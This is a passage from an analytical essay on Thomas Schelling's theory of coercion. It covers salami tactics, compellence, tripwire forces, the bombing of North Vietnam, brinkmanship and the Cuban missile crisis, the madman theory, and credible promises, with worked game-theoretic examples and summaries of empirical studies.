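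The threatener can also choose a punishment that starts mild and worsens over time. A landlord may find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the water and electricity than by threatening to drag them out. The hard step for him comes at the start, while the harm is still minor, and the tenants can end their discomfort at any time by leaving. Schelling thought the Allies used a similar tactic in June 1945, after Charles de Gaulle's forces occupied a province in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. The French forces left without a fight.

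The target also needs a tolerable way to comply. Schelling compared an enemy with no such option to a trapped lion. He saw a related danger in threatening all-out retaliation for any offence, because an enemy who decides to offend anyway has every reason to begin with an all-out attack. A graded threat leaves the enemy with something to lose after a small offence.

### Advancing in steps too small to punish

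A rival can exploit a threat that cannot be scaled to the provocation. If the only threatened response is war, the rival can advance in steps that are each too small to be worth a war. Schelling called these "salami tactics".

Suppose a defender holds territory worth 60, and a war to keep it would do him harm worth 40, so his threat to resist an invasion of the whole territory is believable. But the rival, who also wants to avoid war, can take the territory in ten slices worth 6 each, and a war at any stage would save only the slices that are left.

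1. Once four slices have gone, the other six are worth 36. The defender would rather lose them than fight, so the rival can take them all.
2. If the rival reaches for the fourth slice, the defender therefore stands to lose seven slices, worth 42. He would rather fight, since a war costs 40.
3. The rival can work this out, and stops after three. The defender lets those three go, because losing 18 is better than a war.

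The defender loses almost a third of the territory even though neither side has made a mistake. In practice either side could easily misjudge the limit. The rival could start a war by taking one slice too many, or the defender could lose everything by letting the fourth slice go in the hope that it will be the last.

A defender with a smaller response, sufficient to protect one slice at a loss of 3, would use it every time, and the rival would gain nothing by slicing. This is why Schelling advised against defining aggression by some critical amount. But he also noted that a government visibly ready to fight a limited war gives its enemies less reason to believe it would choose massive retaliation, because it has kept a lesser evil for itself. For minor encroachments this loss of credibility is probably worth accepting, since few people would have believed the larger threat anyway.

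### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrent threats are mostly meant to stop someone from starting an act. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling coined the word "compellence" for using threats to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. A state that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait, but one that wants to compel has to take the initiative and often has to keep inflicting punishment until the other side gives way. According to an essay on Schelling's theories in Military Strategy Magazine, he thought the compelling state also had to set a specific deadline that left enough time to comply, and credibly promise relief. Without a deadline, the target can always put off complying.

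Many scholars think that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, lists several of their reasons. Schelling suggested that a compellent threat is less believable because the threatener has to make the first move. Others have argued that giving way invites further demands, that it is humiliating, or that people will accept greater risks to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain. But by the 1980s, critics had begun to question whether compellence is harder.

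Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. He counted a threat as successful if the target complied in full.

| Type of threat | Successful threats |
|---|---|
| All threats | 87 of 210 (41%) |
| With a show of force | 81 of 162 (50%) |
| Without a show of force | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Challenger had the higher military spending | 59 of 163 (36%) |
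| Challenger had the lower military spending | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Nuclear challenger against a non-nuclear target | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Challenger without that nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 (46%) |

Threats accompanied by a show of force succeed more often, which fits Schelling's view that actions are better evidence than words. But governments that mobilise troops may also be the ones that care most about the dispute, and their targets might have given way without the mobilisation.

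Governments choose whom to threaten and what to demand, so it would be an even greater mistake to conclude that military power makes threats fail. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has a special reason to expect success. A strong state may get easy concessions without making an explicit threat, so that only its hardest cases enter the data. Sechser has also argued that targets have more reason to resist a powerful challenger, because they worry about what it will demand next. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found a 30 per cent success rate for nuclear compellence. They make a similar point about selection, expecting nuclear weapons to affect the outcome mainly when the parties hadn't already taken them into account in deciding to enter the crisis.

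The overall success rate also depends on how Sechser selected and classified threats. He included threats that may have been insincere, such as the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003, which some observers think would have led to an invasion whatever Iraq replied. If a challenger wants a war, it isn't fair to count the war as a failure of its threat. Sechser excluded threats made during wars, threats against rebel groups and demands that nobody stated explicitly. If the target refused and the challenger then took what it wanted by force, as when the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, he counted the threat as a failure.

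His figures can't show whether compellence is harder than deterrence, because nobody has a comparable list of deterrent threats. Some of the most important ones, such as "do not invade", can work without anyone stating them. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies of deterrence on similar grounds, arguing that researchers have great difficulty identifying successes and inferring what a challenger intended.

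They had also questioned whether observers could always tell the two kinds of threat apart. When the United States threatened China over Taiwan in the 1950s, Americans thought they were deterring an attack, but Beijing thought they were forcing China to accept an unnatural division of the country. Sechser classified threats by who physically held what. He left out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, for example, because American forces hadn't yet crossed the border. His rule classifies cases consistently, but a government that feels robbed of a territory may still react to a deterrent threat as if it were compellent.

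### Do tripwires deter?

A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, placed where an attacker would have to kill its members. During the Cold War the United States had about 7,000 troops in West Berlin, and its allies brought the total to about 12,000. These troops couldn't have held the city against the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would engage so much American pride and reputation that the United States would have to fight on, and that the Soviet Union had stayed out of West Berlin because it knew this. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared such a force to the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar.

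Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute this in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They doubt, first, that the deaths of a few soldiers would force a government to go to war. The United States eventually withdrew from Beirut after losing peacekeepers there in 1983, and from Somalia after losing soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. In 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. These forces were not tripwires guarding an ally's border, so the comparison with Berlin is loose, but the cases show that a government can suffer such losses without going to war.

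Reiter and Poast also argue that a tripwire can fail even if the deaths create a strong motive to fight. The attacker may hope to achieve a fait accompli by seizing and fortifying the territory before help arrives. Suppose the defender would lose 10 by abandoning the garrison and 8 by going to war at once. The defender would fight. If the attacker fortifies the territory first and raises the loss from war to 15, the defender would back down. A force large enough to delay the attack could keep that loss at 8. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

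Archival evidence has weakened the Berlin example. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade West Berlin, and that Soviet and East German officials didn't discuss an invasion even as a contingency. They conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. This conclusion is a little too strong, because officials might not bother to discuss an invasion that they all expected to start a war with the United States. But the evidence no longer supports Schelling's confidence that the garrison kept the Soviet army out.

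Korea provides a better test, because the same leaders considered the same invasion twice. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an attack on the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korean officials put the number between 500 and 2,400. In April 1950 Stalin agreed to the invasion after Kim assured him it would succeed within days. Stalin insisted on speed so that the Americans wouldn't have time to respond.

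This is good evidence that Stalin cared about the strength of the American force and hoped for a fait accompli. It is weaker evidence against tripwires like the one in Berlin, because by 1950 only a few hundred Americans remained and North Korean officials had described them as instructors. Stalin could therefore hope to win without a dramatic last stand by an American garrison. He also had new political reasons for a war, including a wish to keep China from challenging his leadership of the communist world. He was wrong to think that the North could win before the United States intervened on a large scale.

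Public opinion experiments are another way to test the idea. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) identifies a wish for revenge and concern for the country's reputation as two reasons why attacks on troops abroad might increase support for escalation. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved of him more if they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar reaction in Britain to the deaths of four pilots. But both studies measured disapproval of a leader who had broken his word, which needn't mean support for a war.

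Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward addressed the question more directly by describing attacks on troops already stationed abroad. In a series of surveys covering different conflicts, they found that the effect was small, appeared only in some situations, or didn't appear at all. Once a war has begun, casualties can have the opposite effect. *Losing on the Home Front?*, which used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, found that battlefield deaths increased public demand for withdrawal.

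These surveys can't show whether tripwires deter, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. A tripwire could work against an attacker who overestimated the public's anger and fail against one who underestimated it. Scholars also still disagree about how strong that anger would be. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism would make even a small force enough to commit a government to respond.

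*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) examined actual deterrence failures since the Second World War. American allies were safer when a larger share of American military power was on their territory, and less safe when it was only nearby. This supports the idea that troops stationed in an ally's territory are more convincing than troops offshore. But they also make the ally harder to conquer, so the finding doesn't show that a token force would be enough. The safest design is a force that an attacker can neither avoid nor quickly defeat. A government that can afford only a token force should use it to supplement some other means of making an attack fail.

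### The bombing of North Vietnam

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, seems to apply Schelling's advice about dividing a threat into small steps. The United States increased the pressure gradually, hoping that the prospect of worse to come would persuade Hanoi to negotiate on American terms and stop supporting the war in the South, but Hanoi did neither during more than three years of bombing.

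The full extent of Schelling's own part in the campaign is unclear. According to the essay in Military Strategy Magazine, he advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, on the direction of the war, and his theories presumably shaped what McNaughton expected from the bombing. Schelling's biographer, Robert Dodge, vigorously disputes the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of Schelling's role. Schelling later claimed that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War.

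Schelling broke with the government only in 1970, over the invasion of Cambodia. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) describes how he led a group of Harvard professors to the White House to tell Henry Kissinger that they had lost confidence in the administration's foreign policy. That protest is not evidence of what he had advised about the bombing five years earlier.

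The campaign shows how much graduated pressure depends on knowing how strongly the other side values its aims. Suppose Washington can inflict harm worth 10 a month for a year, and believes Hanoi values its aims in the South at 60. If Hanoi expects the whole campaign, it should give way at the start, since refusing would bring 120 in harm. But if Hanoi actually values those aims at 200, it will endure the whole year, and it will learn nothing from the early raids that changes its mind.

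After a few months of defiance, Washington can't tell whether Hanoi values its aims at 200, or values them at 60 and doubts that the bombing will continue. More bombing might work in the second case but would be useless in the first. Even if the original estimate of 60 was right, after seven months Washington has only 50 left to inflict, so Hanoi no longer has a reason to concede. Schelling recognised this when he wrote that the power to hurt works best while one still holds it in reserve.

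Small steps can therefore backfire. A light first raid might suggest that the attacker is willing to go further or that he is afraid to. The target also gets time to adapt, for example by moving its factories or preparing its people for a long war.

Military Strategy Magazine criticises Schelling for assuming that enough pain will make anyone prefer to negotiate, and for leaving out passion and the possibility that one side will accept any loss. Schelling later said that the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the South, hadn't been rational. That was a poor defence, because in his own theory a player can be rational and still value victory so much that no punishment the other side can threaten would outweigh it.

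Schelling had recognised this difficulty in 1960, when he remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a British or French officer might find it hard to guess how terrible a penalty it would take to deter a Mau Mau fighter in Kenya or an Algerian terrorist. The bombing of North Vietnam doesn't refute his account of how threats work, since Hanoi may have doubted that the bombing would stop if it complied, expected the Americans to tire first, or cared too much about the South for any bombing to outweigh. But the Americans needed to know these things before they started, and the theory gave them no way to find them out.

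## Threatening a risk when the full threat would not be believed

Two governments with nuclear weapons are quarrelling over a road into a divided city. Each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack, so neither would choose to fight a nuclear war over a road, and each knows this about the other. The penalties described in earlier sections do little to make a threat of war believable here, because no forfeit or lost reputation is worse than the war itself. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) adds a second puzzle. Since each side can do the other unbearable harm, one might expect the two threats to cancel out and give neither side any influence.

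Schelling answered that a government can threaten a risk of disaster. It would never choose to go to war over the road, but it might take a step that has a small chance of leading to war.

### How large the chance has to be

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling first worked out how much risk a threat needs. Column moves first and complies with a demand or defies it. Row can then punish Column, which hurts them both. In the table, *X* and *Y* are positive numbers.

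| | Column complies | Column defies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row doesn't punish** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row punishes** | 0, 0 | −*Y*, −*X* |

Suppose Row can arrange for defiance to bring punishment with probability *q*, and the threat has a probability *P* of failing for some outside reason. Column may not have heard it, may no longer be able to comply, or may be one of the few people who don't mind the punishment.

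1. Column gets 0 by complying. Defying gives 1 with probability 1 − *q* and −*X* with probability *q*, which averages 1 − *q*(1 + *X*).
2. Column therefore complies if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*).
3. Row gets 1 if the threat succeeds. If it fails, Row loses *Y* with probability *q*. Row's average is 1 − *P* − *PqY*.
4. Row gets 0 by making no threat, so the threat is worth making only if this average is above zero.

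Let *X* be 4, *Y* be 9 and *P* be 0.2. Any *q* above 0.2 is enough to make Column comply. If Row makes the punishment certain, the threat is worth 1 − 0.2 − 1.8 = −1, and Row would do better to make no threat. If *q* is just above 0.2, the threat is worth about 1 − 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.44. Making the punishment certain is no more persuasive, but it makes every failure five times as harmful to Row.

| Chance that the threat fails anyway | Value to Row of certain punishment | Value to Row of a one-in-five chance |
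|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0.44 |
| 40% | −3.00 | −0.12 |

With these payoffs, a threat that is certain to be carried out if it fails is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 10 per cent, and the smaller threat only if that chance is below about 36 per cent.

Row could get the same result from a punishment that was certain but one-fifth as severe, if one were available. Schelling imagined someone who has a grenade and wishes he had tear gas. By threatening only a chance that the grenade will go off, he can reduce his threat to the size he wanted. Chance matters most when the only available punishment is enormous and can't be divided, as with all-out war.

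Schelling pointed out that the advice to choose the smallest effective *q* assumes only two kinds of target. Some are like burglars who steal for money, who can all be deterred by the same risk of prison, and the rest are like burglars who steal for fun, who can't be deterred at all. If targets vary more than this, a larger risk will deter more of them. Suppose that, of ten possible targets, six would lose 4 from the punishment, two would lose 3, and two can't be deterred. A *q* just above 0.2 deters six and is worth −0.12 to Row. A *q* just above 0.25 deters eight and is worth 0.35. A threatener who doesn't know the target well may therefore need a margin of safety.

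The threatened punishment can also happen by accident. A guard dog may bite a legitimate visitor, and a fiercer dog will probably bite more of them. Suppose that a target who complies runs one-fifth of the risk that a defiant one would, and that the threat fails for no other reason. If punishment for defiance is certain, a compliant target still has a 20 per cent chance of suffering it, and the threat is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 to Row. If *q* is 0.2, the chance of an accident is 4 per cent and the threat is worth 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60. Again, only the smaller threat is worth making.

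### Giving up control of the outcome

Threatening a risk of war is no more credible than threatening certain war if the threatener must still decide whether to start it. Suppose a government announces that it will spin a wheel and start a nuclear war if the pointer stops on a marked fifth of the dial. If the pointer does stop there, the government must still choose whether to start the war, and it would still rather not. A government that says "we may retaliate" does no better, because it admits that it has kept the choice.

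Schelling called his solution "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts a process that could end in disaster whether or not anyone chooses that outcome. If one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water," the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat, it may tip over even if he doesn't want it to, so the other person has a reason to row.

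As a pure case of this kind of threat, Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel and a device certain to start a total war if the wheel triggered it. The owner switches the box on, shows the enemy that nobody can switch it off until the enemy complies, and lets the wheel spin once a day. The enemy doesn't have to believe that the owner would ever choose war. Starting the box is the owner's last decision, and he is willing to make it because the daily risk is small.

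The risk has to be small for another reason. A deterrent threat does no damage while the other side behaves, but this one creates a risk of war as soon as the owner makes it. Suppose the enemy needs five days to comply. A box with a 2 per cent chance of war each day carries a risk of about 10 per cent over the five days. With a daily chance of 20 per cent, the risk is 67 per cent, so war will probably come before the enemy can comply.

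Schelling thought that a crisis could create much the same risk as such a box, which no government owns. Forces on alert are more likely to act on a false alarm. Officers far from the capital have to use their own judgement. A cabinet's decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished. Each side may also fear that the other is about to strike first. All this can happen even when leaders aren't unusually careless, and governments can't remove the danger entirely.

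This led Schelling to see limited war as a way of creating a risk of general war. A small force sent to defend a city may have no hope of winning, but by fighting it creates some chance of a much larger war. He compared such forces to a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as the enemy crosses more of them. An enemy who misjudges the defender's intentions then brings on only a risk of general war, and can still withdraw. Schelling suggested, only as his opinion, that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky.

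Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent to give way by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down. He objected to the usual picture of a sharp cliff edge, where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump. If two climbers are tied together on the slope, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can take another step down, and nobody knows exactly which step will make them both fall.

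A threat that only creates a risk of war also remains credible after the enemy ignores it. If a government says it will certainly retaliate and then doesn't, nobody will believe it next time. But if it creates a 5 per cent risk of war and no war follows, the enemy has little reason to think the risk wasn't real, because that was the most likely result anyway.

The side that starts the risk can usually stop it by backing down, so the enemy may hold on, hoping the threatener will give in first. Schelling thought the threatener could still be better off, because it would otherwise have lost without a contest.

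### Who gives way first

Powell modeled this contest mathematically. The longer a crisis lasts, the greater the chance that it has got out of control. Each state decides how much risk it will accept before it backs down. A state gains *w* if it prevails, loses *s* if it submits, and loses *d* in a disaster.

1. If the state submits at once, it gets −*s*.
2. If it runs a risk *r* and then prevails, it gets *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* on average.
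3. The two are equal when *r* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). Powell calls this figure the state's resolve. It is the largest risk the state would run if it were sure that the other side would then give way.

A state that would gain 10 by prevailing, lose 10 by submitting and lose 190 in a disaster has a resolve of 20/200, or 10 per cent. If it would lose 30 by submitting, its resolve is 20 per cent. A state with more at stake can therefore outlast an equally well-armed rival. Powell uses this to explain why the two sides' nuclear threats don't cancel out.

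If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state knows it would lose in the end, so it gives way before running any risk. The states don't need to know each other's exact limits, as long as they agree on whose is higher. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both bear the lower bidder's risk, because both are exposed to the danger until one quits. Uncertainty therefore makes a state bid much less than its resolve. For example, the state whose resolve is 10 per cent might face a rival that is equally likely to quit when the risk reaches 8 per cent or 15 per cent.

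| What the state does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Submits at once | −10 |
| Holds on to 8 per cent, then submits if the rival hasn't quit | −15.2 |
| Holds on until the rival quits | −13 |

The state does best to submit. If it knew that the rival would quit at 8 per cent, holding on would be worth −6 and it would stay in. In one of Powell's own calculations, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent thinks there is an even chance that its rival's resolve is 10 per cent or less, yet it runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

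The danger is greatest when neither side has a clear advantage in resolve. A state gains if its rival thinks it is tough, because the rival will then quit sooner. Powell also cites Barry Nalebuff's result that if crises became dangerous more quickly, states would quit sooner and the total risk they ran would be the same.

In this model, the size of a state's arsenal matters only if it changes what the state would lose in a disaster. If the state in the example could destroy enough enemy missiles to reduce its loss from 190 to 90, its resolve would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Matthew Kroenig tested for such an effect in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). In 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, the side with the superior nuclear force was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength. He also found some support for the idea that the political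 stakes matter. The sample is small, and pairings from the same crisis aren't independent, so the result is suggestive at best. It fits poorly with Sechser's finding, in the previous section, that nuclear states rarely succeeded in compelling non-nuclear ones.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles being set up in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing the sites or invading the island, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

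The blockade could keep more weapons out, but it couldn't remove those already on the island. It put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, largely because it might escalate. A Soviet captain might refuse to stop, an American destroyer might open fire, and the Soviet Union might respond at sea or in Berlin. The United States also put its nuclear bombers on their highest alert of the Cold War. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on the two ends of a rope with the knot of war in it, and that if they kept pulling, neither might be able to untie it.

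Several events went beyond anything the two leaders had ordered.

| Event | What the leaders didn't control | Who knew about it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba | Commanders on the island acted without Moscow's permission | Both governments |
| Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace | The pilot was lost, and the American fighters sent to meet him carried nuclear missiles | Both governments knew about the flight |
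| American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface | The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and had lost touch with Moscow | Washington didn't know about the torpedo |
| American radars gave false warnings of missiles | Crews had hastily turned the radars to face south | American commanders |

The B-59 incident happened on 27 October, the same day as both U-2 incidents. One officer on board later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped calm him. Other witnesses have disputed parts of this account, so nobody can say how close the crew came to firing.

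That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States had already offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Robert Kennedy added that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as the Soviet government kept this secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey in 1963, and American officials denied for years that there had been a deal.

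Much of this fits Schelling's theory. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading American officials thought a nuclear war could start without either side making a calculated decision to start one, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence Soviet choices. The theory requires all three of the American side.

The submarine B-59 fits less well. It may have been the most dangerous part of the crisis, but Kennedy didn't know about the risk, so it couldn't frighten him into a concession. A hidden commitment fails to influence an opponent for the same reason. The shooting down of the U-2 was different, because both governments knew about it and could see that they were losing control of events.

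The concessions show that the risk influenced both leaders. In Powell's model, a promise not to invade Cuba would reduce what Khrushchev lost by submitting. If it cut the loss in the earlier example from 10 to 2, his resolve would fall from 10 to 6 per cent. The offer on Turkey seems not to have affected his decision to withdraw. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, concluded that he had already made it when Dobrynin's report arrived. If they are right, Kennedy gave up the Jupiters because he was frightened too, and the concession may not have been necessary. For decades the public thought that Kennedy had won simply by standing firm, and anyone who drew a lesson about brinkmanship from that account was relying on an incomplete record.

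The crisis can't show how much of the result was due to the shared risk. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and its conventional forces could have overwhelmed those in Cuba. Khrushchev might have backed down for either reason, even if he had been sure that neither side would lose control.

### Did leaders exploit the risk or try to reduce it?

Kennedy doesn't seem to have wanted to frighten Khrushchev as much as possible. He let a Soviet tanker through the blockade, and he didn't retaliate when a U-2 was shot down, although his advisers had earlier favoured attacking any site that did so. Richard Betts and Trachtenberg both took brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to run risks, and Kennedy's restraint would count against that version of the theory.

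Powell replies that they misunderstood it. In his model no state wants to raise the risk. Each state holds on because backing down would be worse, and it hopes at every stage that the other side will quit. This is a good answer to the charge that brinkmanship requires recklessness, but in the simplest version of the model, a state can only choose when to quit. It can't make the crisis less dangerous while still pressing its demand, as Kennedy did when he let the tanker pass. Powell acknowledges this limitation and leaves it for later work.

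*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) lets the challenger choose how much military power to use and assumes that using more also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. In the model, the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. This would help explain why nuclear states often fight with restraint.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reaches the less comforting conclusion that a state fearing a nuclear accident may attack with overwhelming force to end the war quickly. The paper assumes that the risk depends on how long the fighting lasts. Wars between equals tend to last longer, which gives accidents more time to happen. By Schram's formula, if an evenly matched war has a 9 per cent chance of turning nuclear, a war in which one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning has only about a 3.4 per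 cent chance. Schram thinks this motive helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively.

The two models give different results because they assume different sources of danger. A sudden, massive attack is short, but it could terrify the other side into using nuclear weapons, a possibility Schram leaves for future research. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a sensible way to treat such disagreements by arguing that no single model is right for every nuclear crisis. Brinkmanship is one of its four models, and it is least useful when one side could disarm the other by striking first, since that side has a reason to choose war deliberately.

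### Whether chance can do without human choice

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory has a gap, because an accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself. After a plane goes down, or even a weapon goes off by mistake, some leader still has to decide to fire. A perfectly rational leader would never do so, and if everyone were sure that both leaders were rational, the accident would frighten nobody. In their version of the slope, a climber who slips lands on a ledge, where she can choose to go further down or climb back up.

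They attribute the missing risk to human behavior. A leader may panic, lose his temper, want revenge, act on a false alarm or misread the enemy's intentions. A subordinate with authority to fire may make the decision for him. Since neither side can be sure how the other's leader will react under strain, a threat can be believable even though carrying it out would be irrational.

The shooting down of a U-2 over Cuba supports their main point. Soviet officers fired without Moscow's permission, which is the kind of accident Schelling had in mind, and it didn't lead to war because Kennedy chose not to respond. The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 also supports it, since the decision whether to fire a nuclear torpedo lay with a few tired men on board.

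Schelling listed panic, madness and mistakes about the enemy's intentions among the ways a war could start, so Pauly and McDermott overstate their case when they accuse him of leaving people out. They draw on that list for their own categories. Their main contribution is to explain why leaders may misjudge the risk. People at the top of an organisation tend to overestimate how much they control. They also tend to see the other side as more united than it is, so an American president might easily have assumed that Khrushchev himself ordered the attack on the U-2.

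This makes brinkmanship more dangerous than Powell's model implies, because leaders who overestimate their control will stay in a crisis longer than they should. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, because Powell's formula requires only three payoffs, but nobody can calculate in advance when a particular person will lose his temper. Pauly and McDermott illustrate their argument with historical examples but don't test it against a set of crises, so we still don't know how often emotion decides such contests.

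### Does it help to look mad?

If the danger comes from leaders who might act irrationally, a leader could try to gain influence by seeming irrational. People call this the madman theory and associate it above all with President Richard Nixon. In October 1969 he sent nuclear-armed bombers towards the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to end the war. The legal scholar Jamie Rowen recounts in All Rise News' *'Madman Theory' Fallacy* that the Soviet leaders didn't believe Nixon would start a nuclear war over Vietnam, and that he called the operation off.

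Unlike brinkmanship, the madman theory depends on the other side believing that a leader is mad. Someone who rocks a boat can be known to be sane and still create a danger, because the boat may capsize whether or not he wants it to. Madness is much easier to fake than that danger, so it is easier to doubt.

McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes four types of madness in leaders. A leader may calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, or may not weigh consequences at all, and either kind of madness may be limited to a particular issue or be a general trait. As Rowen summarises her research, a leader with extreme preferences in a particular situation may succeed, while one who seems mad by nature probably won't.

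One likely reason is that a threat must come with an assurance that the target will be safe if it complies. The target in the earlier example gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying without punishment and −4 if punished. If a leader seems wild enough to punish defiance half the time, defying is worth −1.5, and the target should comply. But if the same leader also seems 40 per cent likely to inflict the same punishment on a target who has complied, complying is worth −1.6, and the target might as well defy him. A leader who is fanatical about only one issue avoids this problem, because the target can expect to be safe once it gives way on that issue.

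Evidence from actual disputes mostly counts against the madman theory. In *Crazy like a Fox?*, the first large statistical test of the theory, McManus used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She found that such a reputation harms general deterrence, a state's ability to keep others from challenging it in the first place. LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, which summarises an early version of the paper, reported that leaders who seemed "really mad" could get away with some provocations but seldom changed the status quo to their country's advantage. Truly unstable leaders are also likely to make strategic mistakes, so bad decisions as well as reputation may explain their poor results.

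Experiments can avoid that difficulty by describing leaders who differ only in how mad they seem. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but did him significant damage at home. An adversary who sees that damage may doubt that he can keep up the act. These results are more favourable to the theory than most earlier research, but survey respondents aren't in the position of a government deciding whether to give way.

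President Trump's threats have revived the question. The Bulwark's *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman*, a review of a history by James Boys, describes how Trump's first-term threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea led to no progress on its nuclear weapons. In his second term, during a war with Iran, he threatened that "a whole civilization" would die that night, and the two countries then agreed to a two-week ceasefire. All Rise News points out that Iran kept control of the Strait of Hormuz and that Trump accepted as a basis for negotiation the plan Iran had put forward before the threat, which makes it harder to count the ceasefire as a success for the madman theory.

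The review also describes an exchange from 1998, when the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević asked the American envoy Richard Holbrooke whether the United States was crazy enough to bomb his country over Kosovo. Holbrooke said it was. He was telling the truth, but Milošević did not give way, and within a few months American aircraft were bombing Serbia.

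## Making promises believable and reducing the fear of attack

A threat depends on a promise that its targets will be safe if they comply. That promise can be as hard to believe as the threat, because whoever makes it may later benefit from breaking it.

Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation, and Schelling explained why a corporation would want it. Suppose a firm needs $100 for a project that will return $150, and offers to repay the lender $120. If the lender can't sue, the firm does best by keeping all $150. The lender foresees this and refuses, so the firm gets nothing. If the lender can sue, the firm will repay the loan and keep $30. The firm therefore benefits from being open to lawsuits when it seeks the loan, even though it would prefer immunity once it has the money.

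A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can enforce it or release the promisor from it. The house buyer in an earlier section couldn't have made his bet with the seller, because the seller would have released him at once to get a higher price. A lender has no such reason to release a borrower.

When no court can enforce it, a promise that would benefit both sides may be impossible to make. A kidnapper wants to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but he'll have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper. In John Collier's story "Wet Saturday", a man stumbles on a murder, and the culprits force him at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other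 evidence against himself. This binds him to silence but gives him no hold over them. Schelling thought the man should have insisted on evidence that incriminated the murderer too.

Sometimes people are better off if they can't make a binding promise. A secret ballot stops a voter from selling his vote, because he can't prove how he voted, and for the same reason it protects him from anyone who would force him to vote a certain way. Governments discourage gambling partly by refusing to enforce gambling debts. But when the law doesn't enforce promises, whoever can enforce them privately can gain power. During Prohibition, when American law gave liquor labels no protection, only the bigger gangs could guarantee the quality of what they sold, which helped them monopolise the trade.

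### When one promise is enough

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs below are in the order (Row, Column).

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
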